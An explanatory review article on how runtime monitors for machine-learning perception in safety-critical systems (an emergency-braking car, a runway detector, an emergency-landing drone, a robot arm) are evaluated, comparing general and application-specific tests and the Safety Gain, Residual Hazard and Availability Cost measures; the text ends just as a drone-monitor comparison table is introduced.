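# General and application-specific evaluation of safety-critical machine-learning systems

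## What do "general" and "application-specific" evaluation mean for a safety-critical system?

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with cars, aircraft and surgical robots. Many of these systems now use machine learning for perception, which means estimating what is around the machine from camera images and other sensor signals. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list four reasons these models are hard to check in advance: nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, for example; the workings of a neural network are hard to trace; the range of possible images is too large to cover; and networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

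Testing before deployment doesn't catch every error, so designers often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model's outputs during operation and raises an alert when it classifies one as unsafe. Monitors also make mistakes, so they need to be evaluated too. A general evaluation puts every monitor through the same test, regardless of the model or machine it will be used with. An application-specific evaluation is designed around one system's model, hazards and working conditions. General tests are easy to reuse and make methods easy to compare, but researchers disagree about how well a good result predicts a monitor's performance in a particular system, such as a car.

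### A pedestrian detector and its monitor

An emergency braking system called SMIRK makes a convenient example, because its developers published the whole design. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, present it together with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. It works in this order:

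1. A radar picks up an object ahead, and software computes the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network that outputs a box around each likely pedestrian.
3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network compresses the image and rebuilds it. This network learned from the detector's training images, so a badly rebuilt image is probably unlike them.
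4. Hand-written rules screen out physical absurdities, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection survives both checks, the car brakes at full force.

The detector is the *monitored model*. The second network and the rules together form the *monitor*.

Every claim about SMIRK's safety holds only within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to work. The term comes from the car industry, and the European aviation regulator has since adapted it to single machine-learning components (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). SMIRK's domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural asphalt road, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. Outside this domain, the developers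 no longer vouch for the system's performance, though an accident won't necessarily follow.

*Hazard analysis* is the study of what can go wrong in a particular system, how badly and how often. In a workshop, SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but also highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. An earlier paper on SMIRK, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), named ghost braking the main hazard because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. That ranking is hard to guess from the detector alone because it depends on an attentive driver, and in a driverless car the order would presumably flip.

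### The four outcomes of a monitor's decision

The model's output is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. By convention a "positive" is a rejection.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | True negative: the system carries on as it should | False positive, or false alarm: the system loses a good output |
| **Model is wrong** | False negative, or missed error: the error reaches the controls | True positive: the monitor catches the error |

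The same words also describe the detector's mistakes, which often causes confusion. A false positive of the detector is a detection of a pedestrian who isn't there, while a false positive of the monitor is an alert about a correct output.

A missed error usually reduces safety, and a false alarm usually reduces availability, the system's ability to carry out its task. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) illustrate both effects with a simulated car in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Their monitor checks the contrast of the camera image and the consistency of the detector's boxes from frame to frame, and any alert stops the car. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the monitor raises no alert, the car hits the pedestrian. If the monitor raises an alert when the detector's output is correct, the car stops on a clear road and arrives late.

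The harm a mistake can do depends on what the system does after an alert. In SMIRK, a rejection by the monitor cancels the braking, so a false alarm about a real pedestrian leaves only the driver to protect that pedestrian. SMIRK makes this worse by treating any object the monitor has rejected once as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. A missed error lets a false detection through, and the car brakes for no reason, which the hazard analysis also counts as dangerous. The monitor cannot help a pedestrian the detector misses, because it receives the image only after a detection.

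Guerin and colleagues also studied another exception, a drone that must pick an emergency landing spot. When its monitor wrongly rejects a good spot, the drone may have to use a worse one or, as a last resort, stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it is. Ferreira and colleagues point out that stopping a car can also be harmful, as with emergency braking on a highway.

### Two questions inside the word "general"

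People who call an evaluation general may mean that it doesn't depend on the model, or that it doesn't depend on the application. An evaluation depends on the model if replacing only the detector would change the test's correct answers. It depends on the application if moving the same detector and monitor to a different vehicle or task would change them. These properties are separate, so there are four kinds of evaluation: those that depend on only the model, only the application, both, or neither.

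| | Ignores the application | Depends on the application |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the model** | Out-of-distribution detection: does the monitor flag images unlike the training data? | Written operating limits: does the monitor flag a car going faster than 70 km/h? |
| **Depends on the model** | Error detection: does the monitor flag images on which this detector is wrong? | Accidents avoided: does the complete vehicle hit fewer pedestrians with the monitor than without it? |

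*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the most general of the four. Researchers mix ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones, such as new kinds of object or pictures with added fog or noise, and score the monitor on how well it tells them apart. The test depends on the choice of training data, but the correct answers are the same for any two detectors trained on the same images, even if only one of them copes with fog. Guerin and colleagues observe that this way of scoring assumes the model can be trusted on familiar images and should never be used on unfamiliar ones.

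Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, reject that assumption and propose scoring monitors on the model's actual errors, an approach they call *out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection*. The evaluator runs the model on every test image and labels each image by whether the output is correct. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard for image classifiers, so a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the image came from. These labels depend on the model but don't account for the vehicle, so every error counts the same. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for a 20 km/h limit counts as much as mistaking a stop sign for a 30 km/h limit.

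A written operating limit, by contrast, depends on the task but not on the model. Dario and colleagues study a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its domain includes a cone of permitted approaches, defined by ranges for six variables. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees to either side. The monitor compares position and attitude readings with these ranges, which are specific to landing but stay the same whichever runway detector is on board. The team also applied the cone to the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset, and only 7,868 fell inside it.

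A practical advantage of limits of this kind is that a safety case can quote a figure for how much out-of-scope use a check catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component approved only for use in Germany. If vehicles abroad make up half of all out-of-scope uses and a location check catches 99% of those, the check catches 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, of all out-of-scope use. The paper finds no comparable figure for more advanced detectors, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a system's scope. Test datasets can show such a detector's false-alarm rate and how it ranks against other detectors, but not its absolute detection rate. However, a monitor could enforce every written limit perfectly and still miss every mistake the model makes within those limits.

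The number of accidents depends on the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulate a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars and corrupt the camera image with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults, over 53 runs. They can replay the same scene with and without the monitor and compare the collisions. SMIRK's developers scripted 38 scenarios for the complete system, 25 with a pedestrian for whom the car must brake and 13 with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which it must not. Such tests can show that a detection counted as an error still leads to the right action. Borg and colleagues show two images in which the detector's box overlapped too little with the pedestrian's true outline and was therefore counted as an error. Had the pedestrian been in the car's path, braking would still have been the right response.

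The same image can receive different verdicts across the table. Suppose a detector trained on images without fog still finds a pedestrian on a foggy road, but the monitor rejects the image.

- As OOD detection, the rejection is correct, because fog was absent from the training data.
- As error detection, it is a false alarm, because the detector was right.
- Under SMIRK's written limits it is correct again, because the domain requires clear weather.
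- At the level of the vehicle, the answer depends on the design. SMIRK would cancel the braking and leave the pedestrian to the driver, while the car of Guerin and colleagues would stop.

The table classifies tests, and any monitor can in principle be evaluated with any of them. Much of the literature does not clearly separate the type of test from the type of monitor. Dario and colleagues note that many methods published as OOD detectors read the model's internal signals or its outputs, so an alert may be caused by an unusual image or by a model error. They would reclassify these methods as OMS monitors and evaluate them on how well they detect the model's errors.

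### Two positions on general evaluation

Guerin and colleagues are sceptical of general evaluation. They write that a monitor's scores hold for one model in one operational design domain, and that nothing guarantees similar results with a different model or in a different use. For safety-critical applications, they do not consider it realistic to define application-agnostic or model-agnostic evaluation procedures. They state this briefly, as a belief, and support it with three worked examples (image classification, the braking car and the drone) in which changing the assumptions changed the monitor's scores. None of the examples changes the monitored model, so their warning about applying results to a different model is based more on argument than on their data.

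Ferreira and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the sceptical paper, seem to take the opposite view in their 2025 journal survey. They complain that researchers pick datasets and metrics to suit their own use cases, which makes monitors for cars, aircraft and ships hard to compare. They call for a unified benchmarking framework that covers several autonomous systems and several metrics.

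These positions need not conflict, because different systems can share a measure but use different tests. A measure is a quantity with a formula, such as the average hazard that a monitor removes. A test also needs images or scenarios, a model for the monitor to watch, and a rule for how much hazard each outcome carries. The sceptical paper proposes three shared measures, Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, and specifies their details differently for each of its examples. For the drone, it omits Availability Cost on the grounds that there is no mission left to protect during an emergency landing.

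Dario and colleagues later applied the same three measures to runway detection, but had to make three new decisions first. They counted an image as hazardous if it had even one false or missing box. They required the predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the usual 0.5, because landing needs to be precise. They also treated each image as independent of the one before it. A team working on a different aircraft could use the same formulas and change all three decisions.

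Both papers contain both ideas. The sceptical paper ends by proposing a benchmark study built from scenarios that represent real applications, and the survey urges designers to derive a monitor's requirements from its system's hazard analysis. The papers still differ on how widely results apply. The survey expresses the hope that researchers can learn which kinds of monitor suit which kinds of task and threat, giving designers a starting point. This requires results from the cars and drones in a benchmark to apply to machines outside it, which the sceptical paper does not guarantee.

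## How are a monitor's benefits and costs measured?

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures based on comparing what happens to the system after a given output when the monitor is in place with what would have happened without it. Safety Gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost (AC) is the task progress lost to the monitor's alarms. Calculating these measures requires a way to score what happens to the system after an output.

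### Rewards and returns

At each time step, two functions each assign a number to the state of the system and its surroundings, such as a car travelling at 40 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The *safety reward*, which comes from the hazard analysis, is high for safe states and low for dangerous ones. The *mission reward*, which the designers choose when they design the system, reflects how well the system is performing its task.

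Most of the harm from a perception error comes later. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the collision may follow a second or two afterwards. Guerin and colleagues therefore add up the rewards of every step after the output, until the episode ends at step T:

safety return at step t = safety reward at step t+1 + safety reward at step t+2 + … + safety reward at step T

The *mission return* is the same sum with mission rewards. Suppose a simulated car has ten steps left. Its safety reward is −1 for each step with a collision and 0 otherwise. Its mission reward is 1 for each step on which it moves and 0 otherwise. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the car hits them on one step, the safety return is −1. If the monitor raises an alert and the car stops in time, the safety return is 0. On a clear road, the mission return is 10 if the car drives undisturbed and 0 if a false alarm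 immediately stops it for the rest of the episode.

### Three differences between returns

S is the safety return and M is the mission return. The averages below cover every input in the operational design domain and give more weight to more likely inputs.

- SG = average of S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)
- RH = average of S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)
- AC = average of M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

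In the example, saving the pedestrian contributes 0 − (−1) = 1 to Safety Gain and nothing to Residual Hazard. If the monitor had raised no alert, the pedestrian would have contributed 0 to Safety Gain and 1 to Residual Hazard. The false alarm contributes 10 to Availability Cost, or 1 when divided by the largest possible return. If all returns are scaled to between 0 and 1, Safety Gain lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the monitor made the system more dangerous.

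When Safety Gain and Residual Hazard are added together, the term for the monitored system cancels:

SG + RH = average of S(perfect model) − S(model alone)

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored model, which does not depend on the monitor. (The paper's sentence introducing this formula has Availability Cost in place of Safety Gain, which must be a slip, since Availability Cost counts mission rewards.) On a shared test set, the two safety measures therefore always rank monitors in the same order, because any increase in Safety Gain lowers Residual Hazard by the same amount.

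The model therefore also limits Safety Gain, so a monitor attached to a nearly perfect detector can't have a high one. Figures from Dario and colleagues show both effects. Their runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The monitor that checks the permitted approach cone had a Safety Gain of 0.046 and a Residual Hazard of 0.156. For a monitor that reads the detector's internal signals, the figures were 0.040 and 0.162. For each monitor, the two figures add up to 0.202, the detector's error rate.

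The team then brightened the images heavily, and the detector's error rate rose to 60.5%. The Safety Gain of a third monitor, which checks simple image statistics such as brightness and saturation, rose from 0.041 on the ordinary images to 0.605 on the bright ones, which means it removed the entire hazard. But its Availability Cost was 0.395, and the two scores add up to 1, so it had rejected every image.

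### Making the measures computable

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, so Guerin and colleagues relax them in two ways. First, they replace the exact return with an approximation based on whatever information is available, because the exact return would require a complete model of how the car and the whole street behave after each output. Second, they replace the operational design domain with a labelled test set, and the perfect model's outputs with its labels, because nobody can list every situation in the domain or state what a perfect model would output in each.

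The evaluator computes the safety return of each test input three times: with the model and its monitor, with the model and a monitor that never raises an alert, and with the correct label in place of the model's output. The evaluator computes the mission return for only the first two cases. The measures are the differences between these returns, averaged over the test set.

Approximate returns range from a one-line rule to a full simulation. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used full simulation, saving the complete state of a simulated robot arm and its control software at regular checkpoints. Any checkpoint could then be restored to try a different response to the same situation, which was done 128,340 times, starting from 1,562 episodes. As a control, *RESCUE* replayed 3,000 checkpoints unchanged, and each replay reproduced the original motion.

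The survey by Ferreira and colleagues discusses the three measures under system-level evaluation. This placement fits when the returns come from a simulated vehicle, but many evaluators have only labelled images and a rule for what counts as correct.

### When every error counts the same

The simplest rule gives a safety return of 0 if the output is wrong and the monitor accepts it, and 1 in all other cases. The mission return is 0 if the output is right and the monitor rejects it, and otherwise 1. Under this rule a wrong output scores 0 without the monitor and 1 if the monitor rejects it, so each true positive adds 1 to the sum behind Safety Gain and no other outcome adds anything. The same reasoning for the other two measures gives, for n test inputs:

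- SG = true positives / n
- RH = false negatives / n
- AC = false positives / n

Dividing Safety Gain by the model's error rate gives recall, the share of errors that the monitor catches. Dividing Residual Hazard by the error rate gives the false negative rate, and dividing Availability Cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false positive rate. These are standard metrics for binary classifiers. An evaluator who uses them to judge safety implicitly assumes that all errors do equal harm and that false alarms are never dangerous.

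Under this rule, Safety Gain plus Availability Cost is the share of inputs that the monitor rejects, which helps check whether a monitor beats chance. In the runway study, the approach-cone monitor rejected 4.6% + 15.9% = 20.5% of the ordinary images. The detector was wrong on about 22% of those, barely more than its 20.2% error rate on all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given a Safety Gain of about 0.041, compared with the monitor's 0.046. The monitor that reads internal signals rejected only 10.6% of images, and the detector was wrong on 38% of them. The approach-cone monitor, however, is not meant to catch the detector's errors.

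The same calculations can reveal problems in published results. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures to compare five monitors for a car's object detector in two ways. The first comparison counts every missed object as an error, and the second counts only misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. A monitor based on a neural network has the fourth-highest Safety Gain in the first comparison and the highest in the second.

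The change in rank is weak evidence that severity affects the ranking, because the figures are inconsistent. Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard should be the same for all five monitors within a comparison, but in the first comparison it ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. The share of images that the neural-network monitor rejects also rises from 8% in the first comparison to 77% in the second. A new definition of hazard cannot change what a given monitor rejects, so the second comparison must have used a differently trained monitor or different data.

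### When errors differ in severity

In a hypothetical example, a model processes 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. Ten of the errors are severe, such as missing a pedestrian in the car's path, and have a weight of 1. The other 90 are mild and have a weight of 0.1. Accepting an error now lowers the safety return by that error's weight, rather than always by 1 as before.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
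|---|---|---|
| Severe errors caught, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Mild errors caught, out of 90 | 66 | 41 |
| SG, all errors equal | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| RH, all errors equal | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| SG, weighted by severity | 0.0106 | 0.0131 |
| RH, weighted by severity | 0.0084 | 0.0059 |

With equal weights A is better, because it catches 70 errors and B catches 50. With severity weights B is better, because it removes 9 × 1 + 41 × 0.1 = 13.1 units of hazard out of a total of 19, and A removes 4 × 1 + 66 × 0.1 = 10.6. Dividing by 1,000 gives the figures in the table. A and B are equal when a mild error counts for a fifth of a severe one, so someone who set the weight at 0.3 would still choose A.

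Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer images. B leads because it caught five severe errors that A missed. If A had caught three more severe errors, with everything else unchanged, it would be ahead again. Severe errors are often rare, so a test set large enough to compare the monitors on plain error counts may be much too small for a comparison weighted by severity.

### Where the assumptions enter

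The weights are the most visible assumption, but the formalism contains others that apply even when all errors count the same.

- *A perfect model is best for both safety and the mission.* Guerin and colleagues assume that if perception is flawless, the rest of the system acts safely and completes its task. Suppose instead that a car brakes so hard for correctly detected pedestrians that other cars run into it. A perfect detector would not prevent this, so it never shows up in Residual Hazard, and a Residual Hazard of zero does not mean that the car is safe. The mission half of the assumption can fail too. In the ten-step example, a detector that misses the pedestrian keeps the car moving for longer than a perfect one would. Availability Cost survives this because its formula doesn't include the perfect model.
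- *The input represents the state of the world.* An image may show a parked van but not the child behind it, in which case one image stands for two very different futures. The formalism also supposes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The SMIRK braking system breaks this if the state leaves out its memory of objects that the monitor has already rejected. The cost of one false alarm then depends on when it comes.
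- *The test set represents the operational design domain.* Each test image has the same influence on the average, so a test set that is half fog describes a vehicle that spends half its life in fog. In the runway study, the image-statistics monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.041 on ordinary images and 0.281 in the thickest artificial fog. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 0.161. If only one landing in a hundred meets such fog, the figure should be 0.043.
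- *All harms fit on one scale.* SMIRK's developers would have to decide how many cases of ghost braking are as bad as one missed pedestrian. A hazard analysis can rank the two without supplying that number, though an evaluator can at least try several weights and see whether the verdict holds.
- *The monitor only accepts or rejects.* Many monitors calculate a score and raise an alert when it crosses a threshold, so each set of results describes the monitor at one threshold. A monitor that asks the car to slow down when it is unsure doesn't fit the formalism without some adaptation.

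### How much availability is a gain in safety worth?

Safety Gain and Availability Cost use different units, and the formalism gives no way to convert one into the other. When Dario and colleagues ran all three of their monitors together, Safety Gain rose to 0.097, about double what any one of them achieved alone. Availability Cost rose to 0.311, which means the landing aid needlessly discarded nearly a third of all images. These two figures are not enough to decide whether such a landing aid is worth having.

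Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoid the problem by converting everything into a single cost. In their tabletop tasks, a model controls a robot arm by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. When the monitor raises an alert, the robot abandons the attempt, resets and starts again. The unit of cost is one reset, and the time taken by an ordinary successful attempt counts as a tenth of a unit.

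One of their monitors raises an alert when the arm has moved too little for too long. On the main test with a model called OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed, always by running out of time at step 220. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, at step 133 on average, so each catch saved an average of 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, counting the reset and a fresh attempt minus the time left in the interrupted one. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. Successful attempts also outnumbered failures by six to one, so there were many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a failure.

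The team calculated from these quantities that the monitor has a net benefit only if it interrupts fewer than 1.01% of the attempts that would have succeeded. It interrupted 7.25% of them. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%.

Standard detection and timing scores were a poor guide to whether a monitor lowered cost. Across several monitors and test sets, 61 of 75 verdicts based on these scores favoured the monitors, but none of 15 comparisons showed that using a monitor cost less than never intervening. The 75 verdicts overlap, so they are not independent tests. The cost result also depends on how often the robot fails. In a separate analysis with a deliberately weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, one monitor lowered the cost.

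These results all come from simulation, with costs that the researchers chose, and failures only lost time. If a failed attempt could injure someone, catching it would be worth far more than 0.09 resets, and the break-even point would move accordingly. Outside these simulations, too, an alarm's value depends on the response it triggers. When the team kept the monitors unchanged but had each alarm trigger a short recovery manoeuvre instead of a full reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Safety Gain and Availability Cost likewise describe a monitor together with one particular response to its alarms.

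### Comparison with selective prediction

Machine-learning researchers could score systems that reject their own outputs long before Guerin and colleagues wrote. In *selective prediction*, an idea from the 1950s, a model may decline to answer. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes such a system with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs, where loss measures how bad an answer is. A system can usually lower its selective risk by answering fewer inputs. The paper's image classifier had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered every time and 0.86% when it answered about 80% of the time.

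The loss can include severity, so selective prediction could handle the example of monitors A and B. With equal weights, it is also easy to convert between the two approaches' measures. Suppose monitor A raises 30 false alarms in addition to catching 70 errors. It then accepts 900 of the 1,000 images, including 30 that are misclassified. Its coverage is 0.9 and its selective risk is 30/900, or 3.3%. Its Residual Hazard is 30/1,000, or 3%, which is the coverage multiplied by the selective risk.

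In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same quantity from within the field and called it *generalized risk*. They consider selective risk the right figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, because it is the chance that this diagnosis is wrong. Generalized risk is the chance that any incoming case will end in an undetected error, and they consider it better for comparing methods across many thresholds. Switching to it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

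The agreement with Residual Hazard ends when a rejection is itself dangerous, because both kinds of risk give a rejected input a loss of zero. For example, a drone might make 100 emergency landings with a model that picks a safe spot every time. The monitor wrongly rejects ten of these spots. In those cases the drone opens its parachute where it is, and five times it lands on a road. The monitor scores well on coverage (0.9) and selective risk (zero). With a safety return of 1 for a safe landing and 0 for a landing on a road, however, Safety Gain is −0.05 and Residual Hazard is 0.05, all of it caused by the monitor.

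Treating rejection as harmless makes sense in the applications researchers usually consider. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) gives the examples of ordering another laboratory test and passing a caller to a human operator, both of which are typically better than a wrong answer. But a drone that can't determine its location over a city may have no such fallback.

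The objection from Guerin and colleagues applies more to coverage and selective risk than to the literature on rejection as a whole. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) includes a model that assigns a fixed cost to every rejection, alongside others that limit risk or coverage. A fixed cost is still the same whether a parachute lands on a road or in a field. *Learning to defer*, in which the model hands difficult cases to another decision-maker, allows the cost to vary. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), the cost of a handover includes the loss from whatever the decision-maker then does, and in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025), it can depend on the input, the correct answer and the expert who takes over. If the parachute is treated as the expert, such a formula can assign a higher cost to a rejection than to the error it was meant to prevent.

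However, these formulas produce a single total, in which many small savings in time could offset a few landings on roads. Keeping Safety Gain separate from Availability Cost prevents this. But Safety Gain is still a net figure, so a monitor that prevents ten dangerous landings and causes five others gets the same score as one that prevents five and causes none.

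## How much does the verdict on a monitor change with the assumptions?

Guerin and colleagues tried their three measures on an image classifier, a simulated car and a drone. In each experiment they kept the model, the monitor and the test data the same and calculated the measures under two definitions of the returns, so any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the definitions. They used simple monitors because they wanted to demonstrate the measures, not to build the best possible monitor.

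### Small photographs with altered brightness

The classifier sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten categories such as cats and trucks. It gets 79% of the ordinary test images right. The team made altered versions of the 10,000 test images by changing their brightness, and then compared two monitors.

Both monitors use features, which are numbers that summarise an image. One takes them from the classifier's third layer, and the other from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learned to compress and rebuild the training images. Both use an anomaly detector for each category and reject an image whose features look too unusual. The team set the thresholds so that each monitor would reject 30% of the training images.

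The two definitions of return were:

- *Error scoring.* The monitor should reject wrong answers and accept right ones, and every error counts the same.
- *Brightness scoring.* The safety return drops from 1 to 0 when the monitor accepts an altered image, and the mission return drops from 1 to 0 when it rejects an unaltered one. The classifier's answer plays no part.

Error scoring gave these results:

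| Source of the monitor's features | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

Under brightness scoring, the auto-encoder monitor had a Residual Hazard of 0.156 and, the team reports, a much higher Safety Gain than the other monitor. It has the higher Safety Gain under both definitions, so the choice of definition doesn't change the ranking on safety, but it does change whether the monitors look useful at all.

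The auto-encoder monitor rejected 48.8% of the images, which is the sum of its Safety Gain and Availability Cost. The classifier was wrong on 38% of those, compared with 32% of the whole test set. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given a Safety Gain of about 0.158, not far below the monitor's 0.184. The monitor that reads the classifier's own features rejected 22.8% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 32% of them, which is no better than chance.

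These figures also cast doubt on the team's explanation that the auto-encoder monitor has a higher Availability Cost because it has no information about the classifier's predictions. A simpler explanation is that this monitor rejects more than twice as many images. A smaller share of its alarms are false, at 62% compared with 68%.

The auto-encoder monitor separates images with altered brightness from unaltered ones fairly well, but barely separates wrong answers from right ones. If the test set contains one altered copy of each original, a Residual Hazard of 0.156 means the monitor caught 69% of the altered images. It must then have rejected about 29% of the unaltered ones, which fits the 30% threshold.

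Brightness scoring doesn't take into account whether the classifier was right. The classifier was wrong on 21% of the unaltered images and, on the same assumption about the test set, right on about 56% of the altered ones. Error scoring counts the classifier's mistakes but doesn't consider how its answers would be used. No vehicle or machine uses this classifier, so no hazard analysis can determine which mistakes matter. Guerin and colleagues don't claim that either definition is better.

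### A pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars

The braking car does have a definite task. It drives through a city street in CARLA, a driving simulator, while the YOLOv5 object detector looks for pedestrians. The car brakes when the detector's box around a pedestrian overlaps a fixed danger zone in front of the car, or when the monitor, which checks contrast and frame-to-frame consistency, raises an alert. The 53 runs of the scene covered twelve kinds of image fault, most at several strengths, and each lasted 220 frames.

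*Frame scoring* applies the error rule to each frame, counting a frame as an error if the detector misses an object or reports one that isn't there. *Accident scoring* uses what happens in the simulation, with the same rewards for collisions and movement as in the earlier ten-step example.

The two definitions use different units, so the table also gives the share of hazard removed, which is Safety Gain divided by the sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard.

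| | SG | RH | AC | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame scoring | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Accident scoring | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

This monitor is good under frame scoring, because the detector was wrong on 74% of the frames that the monitor rejected, compared with 25% of all frames. Under accident scoring, the monitor prevents half of the accidents but also keeps the car from completing most of its journey.

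Availability Cost differs between the two scoring methods mainly because, under accident scoring, any alert stops the car for the rest of the run. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm on a clear road at frame 44 of a 220-frame run. Under frame scoring, this is one bad frame, which adds less than 0.005 to the run's Availability Cost. Under accident scoring, the car loses the remaining 176 frames, or 0.8 of the run. Correct alerts also add to Availability Cost under accident scoring, because the car stops when the detector has made an error too.

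Frame scoring also leaves out where the pedestrian is and what happens next. A single-frame miss while the pedestrian is still well away from the car's path counts as much as a miss just before impact.

The safety result from accident scoring rests on about eight accidents, since Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to 0.15 over 53 runs. The monitor prevented four of them. If it had prevented two more, the share of hazard removed would have been 75%, almost the same as under frame scoring. Treating the eight accidents as a random sample gives the observed 50% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 84%. They aren't a random sample, though, because they come from one scene and from faults whose types and strengths the team selected. The fall from 76% to 50% is therefore weak evidence that frame scoring exaggerates the monitor's safety benefit.

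The rise in Availability Cost from 0.065 to 0.800 is too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs, but it depends on the rule that braking ends the episode. If the car could drive on after 22 frames, it would lose a tenth of the run to the false alarm in the example. A car that restarted in persistent smoke might have to stop again at once, so the total reduction in Availability Cost would depend on how long the faults last.

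Taken at face value, the accident figures are even worse for the monitor than the team's discussion suggests. Without a monitor, stopping the car at the start of a randomly chosen 80% of runs would prevent 6.4 of the eight accidents on average, compared with the monitor's four, and Availability Cost would be no higher than 0.800. With so few accidents, the monitor's poor result may be due to chance, though random stopping would prevent four or fewer only about 6% of the time.

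Two other simplifications affect the safety figures. The simulated car stops from one frame to the next, so a monitor alert one frame before impact saves the pedestrian, as would a detection at that moment without a monitor. A realistic braking distance would probably add accidents both with and without the monitor, so it's hard to say whether Safety Gain would rise or fall. The safety reward also covers only collisions with the pedestrian, so a sudden stop on a clear road never counts as dangerous. SMIRK's hazard analysis treats such ghost braking as potentially fatal.

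### A drone choosing where to land

For the drone, false alarms can make the system less safe. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) analyses what can go wrong when a drone loses its navigation over a city, and identifies busy roads as a place where a falling drone can kill people. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes the system the same researchers then built to choose a landing zone.

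The drone takes a picture from a height of about 50 metres. A neural network labels every pixel as road, building, tree or another category. It works on a reduced copy of the picture, because processing the full-resolution version would take about a minute. Software then finds possible landing zones that contain no road, vehicle or building, and ranks them by estimated hazard. The monitor runs the network again on a small full-resolution patch around the best zone. If any pixel there is labelled as road, vehicle or building, the monitor rejects the zone and checks the next one. If it rejects every zone, the drone uses its parachute.

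Guerin and colleagues tested this monitor on 70 photographs, each in its original form and in five degraded versions, which makes 420 images. They again used two definitions:

- *Candidate scoring* checks whether the monitor rejects the unsafe zones among all those that the software proposes. Its Safety Gain was 0.805 and its Residual Hazard 0.195.
- *Landing scoring* compares the zone the drone finally selects with the one it would have selected without the monitor. Its Safety Gain was 0.108 and its Residual Hazard 0.212.

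The share of hazard removed falls from 81% to 34%. This is a fairer comparison than 0.805 against 0.108, because much of the drop in Safety Gain comes from a change of unit. The 0.805 from candidate scoring appears to be recall, an average over unsafe zones only. In the earlier drone study, the same monitor rejected 80.5% of the unsafe zones on average over the six image conditions. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard also add up to 1 under candidate scoring. If the average covered every zone, this would mean that every zone was unsafe, but the earlier study found many safe ones.

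Candidate scoring thus leaves out the safe zones that the monitor rejects, about 21% of them on average. It also gives a zone at the bottom of the list the same weight as the one where the drone would land.

The drone study also ranks several monitors, which the comparison of 0.805 with 0.108 cannot do. Guerin and colleagues tested the full-resolution check alone and with two additions. An *ambiguity rule* rejects a zone if the network is undecided between a safe and a dangerous category. *Repeated runs* process the patch ten times with random parts of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain the network is. The table gives averages over the six image conditions, and the last column shows how much the monitor improves the landing score.

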